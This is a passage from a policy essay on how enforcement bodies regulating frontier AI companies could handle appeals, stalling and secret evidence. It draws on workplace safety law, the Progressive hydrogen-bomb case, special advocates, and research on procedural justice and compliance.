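Legislators could instead let the activity continue and, if the company loses, fine it for each day of the activity. To remove the expected profit from stalling, the daily fine has to exceed *v* divided by the company's chance of losing. With an 80% chance of losing, the fine has to be more than $25 million a day. This might work well for a breach of reporting rules, but it works badly for catastrophic risk. A company can't pay more than it owns, and its owners may risk all of it on a model they expect to transform the economy.

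Daily earnings are also a poor guide to a training run's value, since the company gets most of the benefit when the run finishes. The size of the fine a court imposes on day 200 doesn't matter if the trained model already exists and the danger is that someone will steal it.

### Factories and mines

American workplace law contains both rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects most private workplaces, and another agency inspects mines. Each can cite an employer for a hazard and set a deadline for fixing it, and the employer can contest either agency's citation before an independent commission.

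Suppose an OSHA inspector finds a metal press without a guard to keep workers' hands out. The employer has 15 working days to contest the citation. If it contests in good faith, and not solely for delay or to avoid penalties, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 postpones the start of the repair period until the commission issues a final order. The press can legally stay unguarded in the meantime. If the danger is imminent, OSHA can ask a federal court to intervene, but it must persuade a judge.

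Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, a mine operator must fix a hazard by the inspector's deadline even if it is contesting the citation. If it doesn't, the inspector can order miners out of the affected area. The commission that reviews citations can grant temporary relief from that order, but only if the operator shows at a hearing that it is substantially likely to win and that relief won't harm miners' health or safety. An AI law could copy this test almost word for word.

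Only a minority of the employers that OSHA cites contest the citation, and some of those who do fix the hazard anyway. The contest rate therefore doesn't measure how many hazards remained in place. But employers facing the most expensive repairs have the most to gain from contesting, so the contested cases could include some of the worst hazards even if the rate is low.

Keeping orders in force doesn't end strategic litigation, as experience in mining shows. After Congress and regulators raised mining penalties in 2006 and 2007, the share of violations that operators contested rose from less than a tenth to about a quarter by 2009. The commission's backlog reached about 16,000 cases. Contesting violations postponed the fines but gave operators no extra time to fix hazards.

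Contests also postponed a more serious penalty. The mining agency could impose much tougher sanctions on a mine with a pattern of serious violations, but it counted only final violations when it screened for a pattern, so contesting a citation kept it out of the count. The Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia had contested many of its citations before an explosion killed 29 miners there in April 2010. A computer error had also kept the mine off the agency's warning list, so contests weren't the only reason it had avoided the tougher sanctions. In 2013 the agency changed its rule so that violations counted as soon as inspectors cited them.

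An AI law could easily contain the same gap. If an enforcement body can withdraw a developer's licence after a third breach, but a breach counts only after the last appeal, the developer has a reason to appeal every breach, even if it obeys each order at once.

A mine operator can often fix a loose roof or a broken fan and reopen within days, so obeying an order before contesting it is a relatively small burden. A frontier AI developer may not know how to make a model safe, so a pause could last as long as the research takes. The argument for obeying first is still strong when the danger is severe, but the developer needs a much faster hearing than mine operators got during the backlog.

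### xAI's suit against Colorado

In 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, won a pause in enforcement of a Colorado law without having to persuade a judge that it was right. The law, passed in 2024, targets discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 9 April, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, arguing mainly that the law would force developers to build the state's opinions into their models. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI also made a due process claim, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later.

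The company, the Justice Department and the attorney general then jointly asked the court to pause the case. A magistrate judge agreed on 27 April, 18 days after xAI had sued. Under the order, Colorado will not open investigations or enforcement actions under the law while the case is on hold (Baker McKenzie, 2026). On 14 May the state replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The pause could outlast that change, since the order gives xAI 28 days after the state adopts a new law or new rules to seek an injunction or amend its complaint (HR Dive, 2026). In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended.

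The lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that Colorado had already begun. The legislature had postponed the law from February to June, and the governor's working group had proposed substantial changes in March, as StateScoop reported before the judge ruled. Weiser also agreed to the pause, so the case is better evidence of how willing a state is to defend its law than of how easily a company can get a court to suspend one.

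xAI did worse where officials fought back. Minnesota banned AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) records that the judge refused an emergency order on 31 July, partly because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. In September he also refused a longer injunction. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of harms favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. A court also refused to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what they train on, and xAI has appealed in both states.

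These were challenges to laws that no regulator had accused xAI of breaking, and none of the laws was about catastrophic risk. Even so, the Minnesota case shows that a judge can refuse within days to reward delay when the law has no automatic stay and the government is ready to defend itself.

### What an 18-month appeal means for AI

Courts work at roughly the same pace from year to year, while AI development has been speeding up. Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's March exclusion was still unresolved more than eight months later, and a complex case with an appeal can easily take 18 months.

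One way to compare the two speeds is to use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

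At that rate, the length of tasks the best models can handle would double five times during an 18-month appeal, a 32-fold increase. If they could handle two-hour tasks when the company appealed, they would handle 64-hour tasks when the court ruled. During a one-month appeal, task length would grow by only about 21%. These figures depend heavily on the doubling time; if it were four months, task length would grow about 23-fold over 18 months.

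The horizon measures capability, and a model with a horizon 32 times longer isn't 32 times as dangerous. Danger also depends on what the tasks are, who can use the model, how good its safeguards are and whether defenders have something equally capable. A model might get much better at fixing ordinary software without getting any closer to designing a virus, or it might cross a dangerous threshold after its horizon doubles once.

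Time horizon is a rough measure even of capability. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Progress is also less impressive on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

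The length of court cases still matters because a case usually concerns a particular model. If an appeal suspends an order against that model, the company may have trained several stronger ones by the time judges decide whether the original was safe. If the order stays in force, rivals may have released models that make the ban pointless, and the company may have lost its place in the market for nothing. A very late ruling is of little use to anyone, so an enforcement body that wants its orders to work should want fast appeals as much as the company does.

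### How states stall

A government can stall an international order without asking a court to suspend it, because it controls the territory where the activity takes place. If an international body tells it to halt a training run, the run continues until the government decides to stop it, and the government can appear to cooperate in the meantime.

An accused state might dispute the body's jurisdiction, ask for the accusation in more detail, object to an inspector's nationality, or offer access to one data centre while officials negotiate over another. Any of these moves may be legitimate. A government that fears spying, for example, has good reason to be careful about who inspects its computers. Other members can't easily tell caution from stalling, and some will welcome an excuse to avoid a confrontation. If the body acts only by consensus, a single ally of the accused state could block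 a decision.

A state deciding whether to stall makes a similar calculation to a company's, except that it may be gaining a military advantage that no fine could offset. A suspension rule also matters less, because the state can ignore an order that legally remains in force. It matters more whether other countries can act while the hearing continues. If they make the advanced chips that the accused state needs, they can withhold new shipments without its consent. They can resume shipments if it wins, but until then every objection it raises prolongs its own shortage.

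That gives the state a reason to want a quick hearing only if it still depends on foreign chips. A state that already has enough chips, or makes its own, can keep the talks going until it has finished training.

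## Does showing the accused the evidence leak dangerous information?

Even a quick hearing can do harm if the accused or its lawyers learn something that they could misuse or pass on. This can happen in three ways:

- *A tip-off:* advance notice lets the accused hide, copy or move what the enforcement body wants to secure.
- *Exposed sources and methods:* the evidence may reveal who informed on the accused or how inspectors caught it.
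- *A hazardous record:* the case file may itself contain something dangerous, such as model weights, an unpatched software flaw or weapons information.

A tip-off is the easiest leak to prevent, because the need for secrecy soon ends. Judges already issue search warrants without telling the target, and an enforcement body could secure a company's weights and notify it an hour later. The target can still challenge the warrant. The UK government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022) cites a 2018 ruling that lets the High Court consider secret evidence when reviewing such a warrant.

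Sources and methods need protection for much longer. An informant may be at risk for years, and a company that learns how inspectors detected one hidden training run can hide the next one better. Courts usually deal with this by withholding details from the accused and letting someone else test them.

If the record contains hazardous information, theft by outsiders may be a bigger worry than disclosure to the accused. A company already has its own model weights, but a copy in a court file gives thieves another place to steal them from. The remedy is to limit how many copies are made and how many people can read them.

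### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the US Department of Energy asked a federal court to stop The Progressive, a left-wing monthly, from publishing an article on the basic design of a hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The magazine planned to publish his article as an argument against nuclear secrecy. By going to court, the government drew attention to other secrets.

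Judge Robert Warren blocked the article in March. He thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing a bomb, though he didn't think it would let anyone build one in a basement. Warren (1979) explained in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that wrongly banning the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation, which nobody could undo.

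The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances and attended closed hearings, but they couldn't tell their clients what they learned there. Morland and the editors refused clearances because they would have had to accept limits on what they could publish. When the magazine later asked Warren to lift the ban, he answered in a classified opinion that the defendants couldn't read, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

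Meanwhile, information was also getting out through the government's own public filings, as DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) describe in *Born Secret*. These four physicists, who had helped the magazine's side, had found Morland's design plausible but couldn't tell whether it resembled a real weapon. Then officials stated in public affidavits that it was essentially correct. The physicists complained in a letter to a senator. The department classified the letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley published it.

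The case also prompted people to look for more information. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a 1956 report on hydrogen bomb design on a library shelf at Los Alamos, because the government had declassified it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, was worried about the case and sent another senator a letter with his own account of how the bomb worked. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case. The Progressive published the article in November. A month later Morland corrected the article, using the 1956 report and Hansen's letter.

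DeVolpi and colleagues thought that without official confirmation the article was almost useless to another country, since it lacked the measurements needed to build a bomb. If they were right, the lawsuit made the article more useful by confirming it. An enforcement body could make the same mistake with AI, because attackers learn from an order against a model that there is something worth finding, even if the grounds stay secret, as they did in the Fable 5 order.

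### Graymail and the 1980 Act

Some defendants threaten to reveal secrets at trial, often ones barely related to the charges, so that prosecutors will drop the case. This tactic is called graymail. For example, an engineer charged with selling a model's weights might insist on discussing every weakness in the laboratory's security in open court.

Congress responded with the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which covers federal criminal cases. The Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024) explains how it works:

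1. The defendant tells the court and the prosecutors in writing which classified information he expects to reveal. If he leaves something out, the judge can bar him from using it.
2. The judge decides whether each item is admissible and gives written reasons. The hearing is private if the Attorney General certifies that a public one could expose secrets.
3. Prosecutors can offer a substitute for an admissible item, such as a summary or a statement admitting the relevant facts. The judge must accept it if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
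4. If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still forbid disclosure. The judge must then normally dismiss the charges, or at least drop some of them or rule against the government on that point.
5. The government can appeal before anyone reveals the information. During a trial, the appeal court must hear the argument within four days and rule within another four.

In the engineer's case, the judge would exclude evidence of any security weakness unrelated to the theft. If a relevant weakness might have let an outsider take the weights, prosecutors could admit that possibility without explaining how. The Act therefore removes most of the leverage a defendant could gain by threatening to reveal irrelevant secrets. If a secret is essential to the defence, the government still has to choose between protecting it and winning the case.

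The Act would be less useful for AI enforcement than this suggests. It doesn't cover civil cases, which would include most challenges to a pause order. In those cases, courts apply the state secrets privilege, which can remove the evidence from the case. The Act also covers only classified information, and much hazardous AI material belongs to companies and isn't classified.

The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016) describes a possible solution to the second problem. When the government prosecuted Thomas Drake, a former employee of the National Security Agency, the judge allowed substitutes for unclassified material because a separate law protected that material. An AI law could protect test questions and reports of software flaws in the same way.

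### Special advocates in Britain and Canada

A British procedure lets the government rely on closed evidence in civil cases. The other party and its usual lawyers leave the room, and a security-cleared barrister called a special advocate represents that party's interests. The advocate can argue for more disclosure, question the government's witnesses, and point out contradictions or possible innocent explanations.

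The main restriction on special advocates concerns contact with the client. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others*, the Court of Appeal explained that a special advocate takes instructions only before seeing the closed material. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to communicate with the client, since even a simple question could reveal what the material contains.

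Canada introduced special advocates in 2008, after its Supreme Court ruled against an earlier secret procedure (summarised in the Federal Courts Reports). The Federal Court of Appeal (2012) confirmed that Canada has a similar ban on contact, which a judge can lift.

In the invented case of the half-trained model, a special advocate could check whether the leaked test results were consistent with each other. But once she had opened the file, she couldn't ask the company's engineers whether the employee had tested a version without its usual safeguards. If nobody had asked before then, the judge might never hear the company's best defence.

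Some of the procedure's strongest critics are special advocates. Thirty-three of them sent a joint submission to a government review, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). According to the blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021), secret evidence is inherently unfair, and the advocate's role is to reduce that unfairness. Angus McCullough, who began this work in 2002, writes in *Washed-up* (2024) that he won't return to it until the government carries out the review's recommendations.

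The reviewer, the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, was more positive, although his remit excluded whether closed procedures should exist. He concluded that they had allowed courts to decide cases they otherwise couldn't have tried. The Campaign Against Arms Trade even won an appeal against the government because of closed evidence.

But Ouseley also found the procedure slow and understaffed. Arguments over disclosure can last months, and judges often have to write both an open and a closed judgment. An AI enforcement body would need an interim order in the meantime.

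### The minimum that the accused must know

In February 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Britain's detention of terrorism suspects without trial. It held that a special advocate can do nothing useful unless the suspect knows enough about the allegations to give effective instructions.

*Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (House of Lords, 2009) repeats the court's example. If the government alleges that a man attended a terrorist training camp at a particular place between particular dates, he can offer an alibi without knowing who reported him. If the government makes only general claims and the decision depends on evidence he isn't shown, the hearing is unfair.

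The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this in June 2009 to three men under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' liberty without a criminal trial. All nine judges agreed that the government couldn't base such an order solely or decisively on evidence it hadn't disclosed even in summary. As Macdonald (2009) notes in *SSHD v AF*, they also rejected any suggestion that it mattered whether disclosure would have changed the result, so a judge must let the accused respond even when the judge feels sure that he has no answer.

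Canada's Supreme Court set a similar standard in 2014 in the case of Mohamed Harkat, whom the government wanted to deport over alleged terrorism. The court upheld the special advocate system but required an "incompressible minimum amount of disclosure". *Secrets fair play and fighting blindfolded* (2014), by the civil liberties group BCCLA, explains that the accused must know enough to instruct his own lawyers and guide the special advocates.

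*Charkaoui II and the Value of Disclosure* recounts an earlier case in which the same court ordered Canada's intelligence service to keep all relevant information and show it to the judge and special advocates. This lets someone check a summary against the original. An AI enforcement body should keep its full test logs for the same reason.

These judgments protect people who have lost some of their liberty, so a company might be entitled to less. In *A core irreducible minimum?*, Hooper finds that British courts have applied the 2009 standard inconsistently in other kinds of cases. If the standard did apply to the half-trained model, the company would probably need to know when the test took place, which version the employee used, and what the model had supposedly done, but not the employee's name.

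### Evidence that nobody can contest

Closed evidence may be wrong, and keeping it from the accused removes the person most likely to notice. The Progressive case shows how easily even an open-minded judge can be wrong. The physicist Hans Bethe, the government's most impressive witness, swore that the public literature didn't reveal the design ideas in Morland's article. Judge Warren agreed, although the 1956 report was available in a library. He refused to appoint a panel of experts because he thought it would only add more opinions.

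When the magazine's lawyers told Warren about the report, he ruled that a mistaken declassification didn't put the information in the public domain. That may have been legally reasonable, but a foreign weapons designer could still have read the report. The lawyers could raise the point only because they knew what the government considered secret.

Officials may also overestimate how much they need to hide. In a 2007 case, the British judge Baroness Hale observed that authorities elsewhere had found, when pushed, that they could disclose more than they first thought. An enforcement body with weak evidence also has another reason to withhold it, since secrecy would save it some embarrassment.

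A special advocate's job would be harder in an AI case. A barrister can spot a contradiction in a witness's account but may not notice that a test gave the model hints, or that a novice could have found the same answers in a textbook. The advocate would need help from an independent engineer or biologist who was also allowed to see the closed file.

### Which AI evidence a body could summarise

An enforcement body could safely disclose a good deal of AI evidence if it separated the allegation from the details that make it sensitive:

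| Evidence | What the company could see | What the body should restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of a hidden training run | The place, the dates and the estimated number of chips | How inspectors detected it |
| An employee's report | The allegation | The employee's name, and details that only a few people knew |
| A test of dangerous abilities | The model version, the type of task, the score and some retired questions | Questions still in use |
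| An unpatched software flaw | The program affected and the severity | Working attack code, at least until there is a patch |
| A model's instructions for making a virus | The full text, for a few qualified people in a secure room | All copies |
| Model weights | Everything, since the company already has them | Copies in the case file, since experts can test the model where it is |

Summaries work best for facts like dates, places and quantities, which the company can check against its own records. A summary can still expose an informant if it gives a date when only two people were in the building.

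Summaries of the evidence work badly when the dispute is about the dangerous details. Suppose the accused company believes its model's instructions for making a virus contain an error that would ruin the virus. If the company sees only a statement that the instructions were usable, it can deny this but can't show the error. Someone on its side has to read the text. This may add little risk, because the company can probably get its own model to produce similar text. The government's notes on which steps would work are more sensitive, because they provide the kind of confirmation that made Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb more valuable.

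A secure room offers less protection if the accused is a state. The state's lawyers may report to the government that wants the dangerous information, and foreign courts can't easily punish them for passing it on. Countries that supply intelligence to an international body, as they do for the UN's terrorism list, may also refuse to let the body's judges see the original intelligence.

### How often protected proceedings leak

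There is little public evidence on this. During the Progressive case, officials saw similarities between the government's secret briefs and Hansen's letter, and suspected that someone had leaked from the briefs. Press reports pointed to scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, where DeVolpi and three colleagues worked. Two of the four had clearance to compare the documents and found no significant similarities. They had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Justice Department announced in September 1980 that it wouldn't prosecute anyone.

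A decision not to prosecute doesn't prove that nothing leaked, and governments have good reasons to keep quiet about leaks they discover. Still, the best-documented disclosures in that case came from public affidavits, a declassification error and an outsider's letter. An AI enforcement body could produce better evidence by recording everyone who opens a closed file and publishing the number of confirmed leaks each year.

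## Does fair procedure make people and companies comply?

An order based on evidence a company cannot see is harder for the company to answer, and may also be harder to accept. Acceptance matters because an enforcement body needs companies to obey a pause when nobody is checking and to report their own problems. Defenders of due process expect fair treatment to encourage both.

For about fifty years, psychologists have studied whether fair procedure makes people comply, mostly in people's dealings with courts and the police. They know much less about companies, and few researchers have tested whether hearings or appeals improve compliance.

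### From mock trials to Tyler's theory

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments on what makes a trial seem fair. In one, students played a business game and then had to answer an accusation of spying on a rival team. Some had a lawyer who argued only for them, while others had a single lawyer who presented both sides to the judge. Students considered it fairer to have their own lawyer, whether they won or lost.

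Thibaut and Walker explained this by distinguishing decision control, a say in the outcome, from process control, a say in what the decision-maker hears. People in a serious dispute may have to let a judge decide, but they still want to choose what the judge hears. On this account, they value a hearing because it improves their chances.

Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found in 1990 that this was only part of the explanation. They gave students a task and had an experimenter set the target. Some students could comment before he chose it, some only after he had told them his choice was final, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who commented too late to change the target thought it fairer than did those who couldn't comment.

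Judging by the experiment, a later hearing that the company can still win should seem fairer than a chance to complain about a final decision, though it may never seem as fair as a prior hearing.

Tom Tyler built these findings into a theory of why people obey the law. He argues that people also treat procedure as a sign of whether an authority respects them. In his work on policing, people judge procedures by whether they can tell their side of the story (voice) and whether officials decide on the facts and apply the rules consistently (neutrality), are polite and observe people's rights (respect), and seem to be trying to do the right thing (trustworthy motives). People who see these qualities are more likely to think the authority is entitled to be obeyed, which is what Tyler means by legitimacy. They then obey more often, even when the decision goes against them or they are unlikely to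 get caught.

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and about half of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. People who considered the police and courts legitimate said they broke these laws less often. Respondents' views of legitimacy depended more on how fairly the authorities had treated them than on whether they had got the result they wanted.

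If the theory holds for AI companies, a developer that loses a fair hearing would probably not only switch off the machines named in the order, but also decide against continuing the work through a foreign partner and report the next problem it finds.

However, perceived fairness does not always match due process. An official can be courteous and attentive while hiding the evidence, and a company that receives every legal protection may still feel that a hostile agency had made up its mind. Evidence that politeness improves compliance is therefore only indirect evidence that a right of appeal would improve it.

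### Trials on roads and at crime hot spots

The main difficulty with this research is telling whether fair treatment causes compliance. In a 1997 study of men arrested for domestic violence in Milwaukee, Raymond Paternoster and colleagues reported that those who felt the police had treated them fairly were less likely to commit another assault. Their later rate of violence was as low as that of men the police had only warned. But a calmer man may get politer treatment and also be less likely to hit someone again. If that explains the result, teaching the police to be polite wouldn't prevent any violence.

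Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged the whole field's evidence of causation in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017). In many surveys, people who report fair treatment also report more respect for the law. Nagin and Telep argued that upbringing, personality or a neighbourhood's history with the police might explain both, so the surveys couldn't show that treating people differently would change their behaviour.

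Tyler replied in the same journal that his critics relied too heavily on a few police trials. He pointed to laboratory experiments, surveys that followed the same people over time, and research in courts and workplaces. He accepted that researchers knew less about which police practices make people feel fairly treated. His evidence makes the theory more plausible, but an agency needs to know what happens when it changes its own conduct.

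Three field trials tested this by assigning police practices at random. Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) worked with police in Queensland, Australia, who stop drivers at random to test their breath for alcohol. At 30 roadside operations, officers followed their usual, very brief routine. At another 30, they used a script in which they explained that they had chosen the driver at random, talked about road deaths, asked for the driver's views on policing and thanked the driver.

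Drivers who heard the script viewed that encounter, and the police in general, more favorably. However, only about 13% of about 21,000 drivers returned the questionnaire, and the researchers measured attitudes, not whether anyone later drove drunk.

Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford (2015) tried a similar approach with road police in Scotland during the winter of 2013–14, using matched pairs of police units. About 800 drivers replied. The new approach didn't increase drivers' trust in the police, and it left them slightly less satisfied with how officers had treated them. The researchers attributed this partly to poor communication with the officers and to resentment over a recent merger of Scotland's police forces. Some officers took the instructions as criticism of how they already worked. An AI enforcement body could have the same problem if its inspectors saw hearings as criticism from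 management.

David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) ran a more demanding trial in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They gave a small group of officers 40 hours of training in procedural justice and randomly assigned 120 crime hot spots to these officers or to officers without the training. Observers found that the trained officers listened more and were more respectful. The trained officers also made about 60% fewer arrests. During the experiment, crime fell by 14% in their hot spots relative to the others.

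This is the best evidence that fairer treatment can change behaviour, but it doesn't clearly support Tyler's explanation. Residents of the hot spots with trained officers were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used too much force, yet they didn't rate the police as significantly more legitimate. Crime may have fallen for some other reason, such as officers spending their time differently. All three trials changed how officers behaved during encounters on the street or at the roadside, and none gave anyone a hearing, access to evidence or an appeal.

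### Inspectors and managers

A company's response to a regulator depends on more people than a driver's does. The manager who meets the inspectors may respect them but still answer to a board that wants the product released. Resentment can also spread through a company. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) quotes the head of a US nursing home trade association as saying that owners who thought a fine was unfair would recover the money by spending less on residents' food.

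Makkai and Braithwaite's own study followed nursing homes in Australia, where a new national regulator rated each home on 31 standards in areas such as health care, privacy and fire safety. After a visit, the inspectors discussed their ratings with the staff and sometimes returned for more information. The regulator inspected 341 homes again, mostly 18 to 20 months later. Makkai and Braithwaite asked the homes' chief executives how fair the inspectors were, then checked whether homes whose executives considered the inspectors fairer had improved more.

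In the main analysis of 192 homes, a combined score for fairness didn't predict improvement in compliance. The score included consistency, impartiality, respect for rights, the chance to correct mistakes, and control, which meant having a say that inspectors took seriously. When the researchers examined these separately, only control was linked to better compliance. Inspectors who praised good work also got better results, while managers' fear of sanctions made no detectable difference.

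The link with control is less certain than it looks, because the executives answered the fairness questions after the second inspection. Those whose homes had just received better ratings might well have remembered the inspectors as good listeners. Makkai and Braithwaite also considered whether executives with more say had talked the inspectors into higher ratings. They thought this unlikely because independent inspectors who rated 50 of the homes gave very similar scores, but they acknowledged that only better study designs, ideally experiments, could establish what caused what.

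Fairness was much more closely related to what the executives thought of the inspection programme. The correlation between the combined fairness score and satisfaction was 0.54, compared with 0.15 for the home's own rating at the second inspection. This fits Tyler's claim that people care about more than whether they win. It also means that an agency could easily mistake companies' satisfaction for compliance.

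The study tested conversations during inspections. Homes had a right of appeal, but they rarely used it, and no appeal had reached a court. An inspector from New Jersey told the researchers that American nursing homes seldom challenged a ban on new admissions because they could get it lifted by fixing the problem. An AI enforcement body could likewise state in every pause order what the company must do to resume. This would help less if nobody yet knew how to make the model safe.

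The closest study of actual hearings is a 1993 one by Lind and colleagues, which Makkai and Braithwaite cite. In some American civil cases, a court first sends the parties to an arbitrator, and a party that dislikes the award can insist on a trial. Company representatives in these cases were more likely to accept the award if they thought the arbitration had been fair. A hearing that companies consider fair might therefore reduce the strategic litigation that critics of due process fear. However, these companies were deciding whether to accept an award or go to trial in an ordinary civil suit, not whether to obey a safety order.

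In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 717 Americans who handled environmental matters for their companies. Respondents read short stories about a manager and said how likely they were to act the same way. In some stories the manager broke the law by ignoring an order from an environmental agency, neglecting to label hazardous waste, or releasing far more of a toxic substance than a permit allowed. In others the manager did more than the law required by cutting pollution further or improving security at a chemical store.

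Beliefs about fairness and legitimacy made little difference overall. People who thought they should obey even laws they disagreed with were less likely to ignore the agency's order, but no less likely to commit the other two offences. Those who thought regulators should let people defend their behaviour were more willing to improve security, but no more willing to cut pollution.

Rorie and colleagues noticed that the two stories in which such beliefs mattered involved direct dealings with government, and concluded that procedural justice works when managers and regulators are in contact. That is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the stories also differed in other ways. For example, improving security might have appealed to patriotism. The study also tested several beliefs against five kinds of behaviour, so a few links could have appeared by chance.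 Respondents reported whether they valued fair treatment, not whether a regulator had treated them fairly, and the study didn't test hearings or appeals.

A supervisor's request had a more consistent influence, generally making respondents more willing to do what the manager did, whether it was good or bad. A regulator that wins over a company's safety staff may achieve little if the chief executive wants something else.

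### Invitations and warnings

The strongest experiment on companies took place in Vietnam, where the government was preparing a rule to protect workers from hazardous chemicals. For *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, Malesky and Taussig worked with a business chamber that has close ties to the government. The chamber's staff told one randomly chosen group of firms about the draft rule and asked for comments. They gave a second group the same information without asking for comments, and told a third only about the chamber's general work. About a year later, chemical safety experts from the chamber offered to visit each firm, advise it on the rule and judge whether it was complying.

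Firms invited to comment were 8–10% more likely than the others to let the experts in. If every firm that refused a visit is counted as noncompliant, average compliance with the relevant requirements was 42% among the invited firms and 36% in the control group. This gap would disappear if many of the firms that refused were complying, but Malesky and Taussig calculate that it holds as long as those firms were no more than half as likely to comply as the firms that agreed.

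Being invited to comment seems to have mattered in itself. The second group also knew about the rule in advance, so advance knowledge doesn't explain the difference. Getting the rule changed in their favour doesn't explain the invited firms' compliance either, since 72% of them offered nothing clear or substantial enough to affect it, and the benefit was larger when the researchers left out the other 28%. Invited firms also became more likely to think that regulators knew enough about their industry to do the job.

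This result is encouraging for supporters of due process, particularly because opening a factory to outside experts resembles opening an AI laboratory to government testers. But the firms were commenting on a rule that would apply to many companies, and nobody had accused them of anything. Vietnamese businesses often learn about a new rule only when it takes effect or an inspector arrives, so an early invitation to comment may have impressed them. A leading AI company, with lobbyists in several capitals, would probably expect an invitation, and would notice if officials ignored what it said.

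An American experiment suggests a different answer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires building contractors to get a certificate before disturbing lead paint in older homes, but inspects less than 0.5% of renovators a year. In *Sending a Message*, Short, Toffel and colleagues (2026) worked with the agency to test letters to contractors in California who had never had a certificate or had let one expire. They randomly divided 25,000 contractors into five equal groups and counted new certificates after four months.

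| Letter | All contractors | Never certified | Certificate expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain information, plus a warning that the EPA prioritises inspections of uncertified firms | 4.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Plain information | 4.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Plain information, plus the harm lead does to children and others | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Plain information, plus the business a certificate can bring | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
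| No letter | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The warning worked best overall, even though the EPA did no extra inspections. It worked better than plain information only among contractors who had never had a certificate. Short and colleagues suggest some of these contractors had thought the agency didn't know they existed. For those whose certificates had expired, a reminder worked just as well, and the warning did no harm.

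The letters varied in tone and content, but none offered contractors a better hearing or a new right of appeal. The experiment therefore doesn't show that punishment works better than fair procedure, and an agency can use both. It is evidence against the idea that mentioning penalties will drive away people who would otherwise cooperate. The letters had limited influence, since at least 95% of contractors in every group remained uncertified. They may have worked by surprising contractors who didn't know the government was watching them, which wouldn't work on frontier developers because they already know.

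### What the public thinks of agencies

Fair procedure might also help by making an agency look legitimate to people it doesn't regulate. Public support, including among a company's own engineers, can make it harder for the company to defy an order. Feinstein (2024), in *Legitimizing Agencies*, tested what affects perceived legitimacy in experiments with more than 9,000 Americans. Each person read about a decision by one of three US agencies and rated its legitimacy from 1 to 7. The details about how the agency had reached the decision varied between participants.

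Some versions explained that the agency's staff had to be hired for their expertise, that political appointees couldn't reprimand them for disagreeing, and that they had written a technical report giving reasons for the policy. This raised the rating by about 0.2 points. The benefits of information about public participation were less certain, and many of those results weren't statistically significant. Greater control by the president had no consistent effect.

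The decision itself may matter much more than how it is made. Participants gave ratings of around 5.5 to policies on payday loans and truck drivers' hours, but only about 3.4 to a plan to let power plants release more pollution. That gap is about ten times as large as the gain from independent experts. Feinstein suspects that people disliked the pollution plan, but the policies also came from different agencies, which could explain part of the gap.

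In *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, Feinstein and Walters later tested more ambitious kinds of participation, partly to answer Bagley's doubt that procedure creates legitimacy. In their first study, about 4,000 people read that the US aviation regulator was considering raising the retirement age for airline pilots from 65 to 75, then rated the agency on qualities such as fairness, trustworthiness and legitimacy.

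The average score was 4.42 when the agency decided on its own. It was 4.57 when anyone could comment on the proposal, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It was 5.05 when the agency also brought together airline executives, union leaders, safety advocates and passengers to work out a proposal before asking for comments. Supporters of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris gave broadly similar answers.

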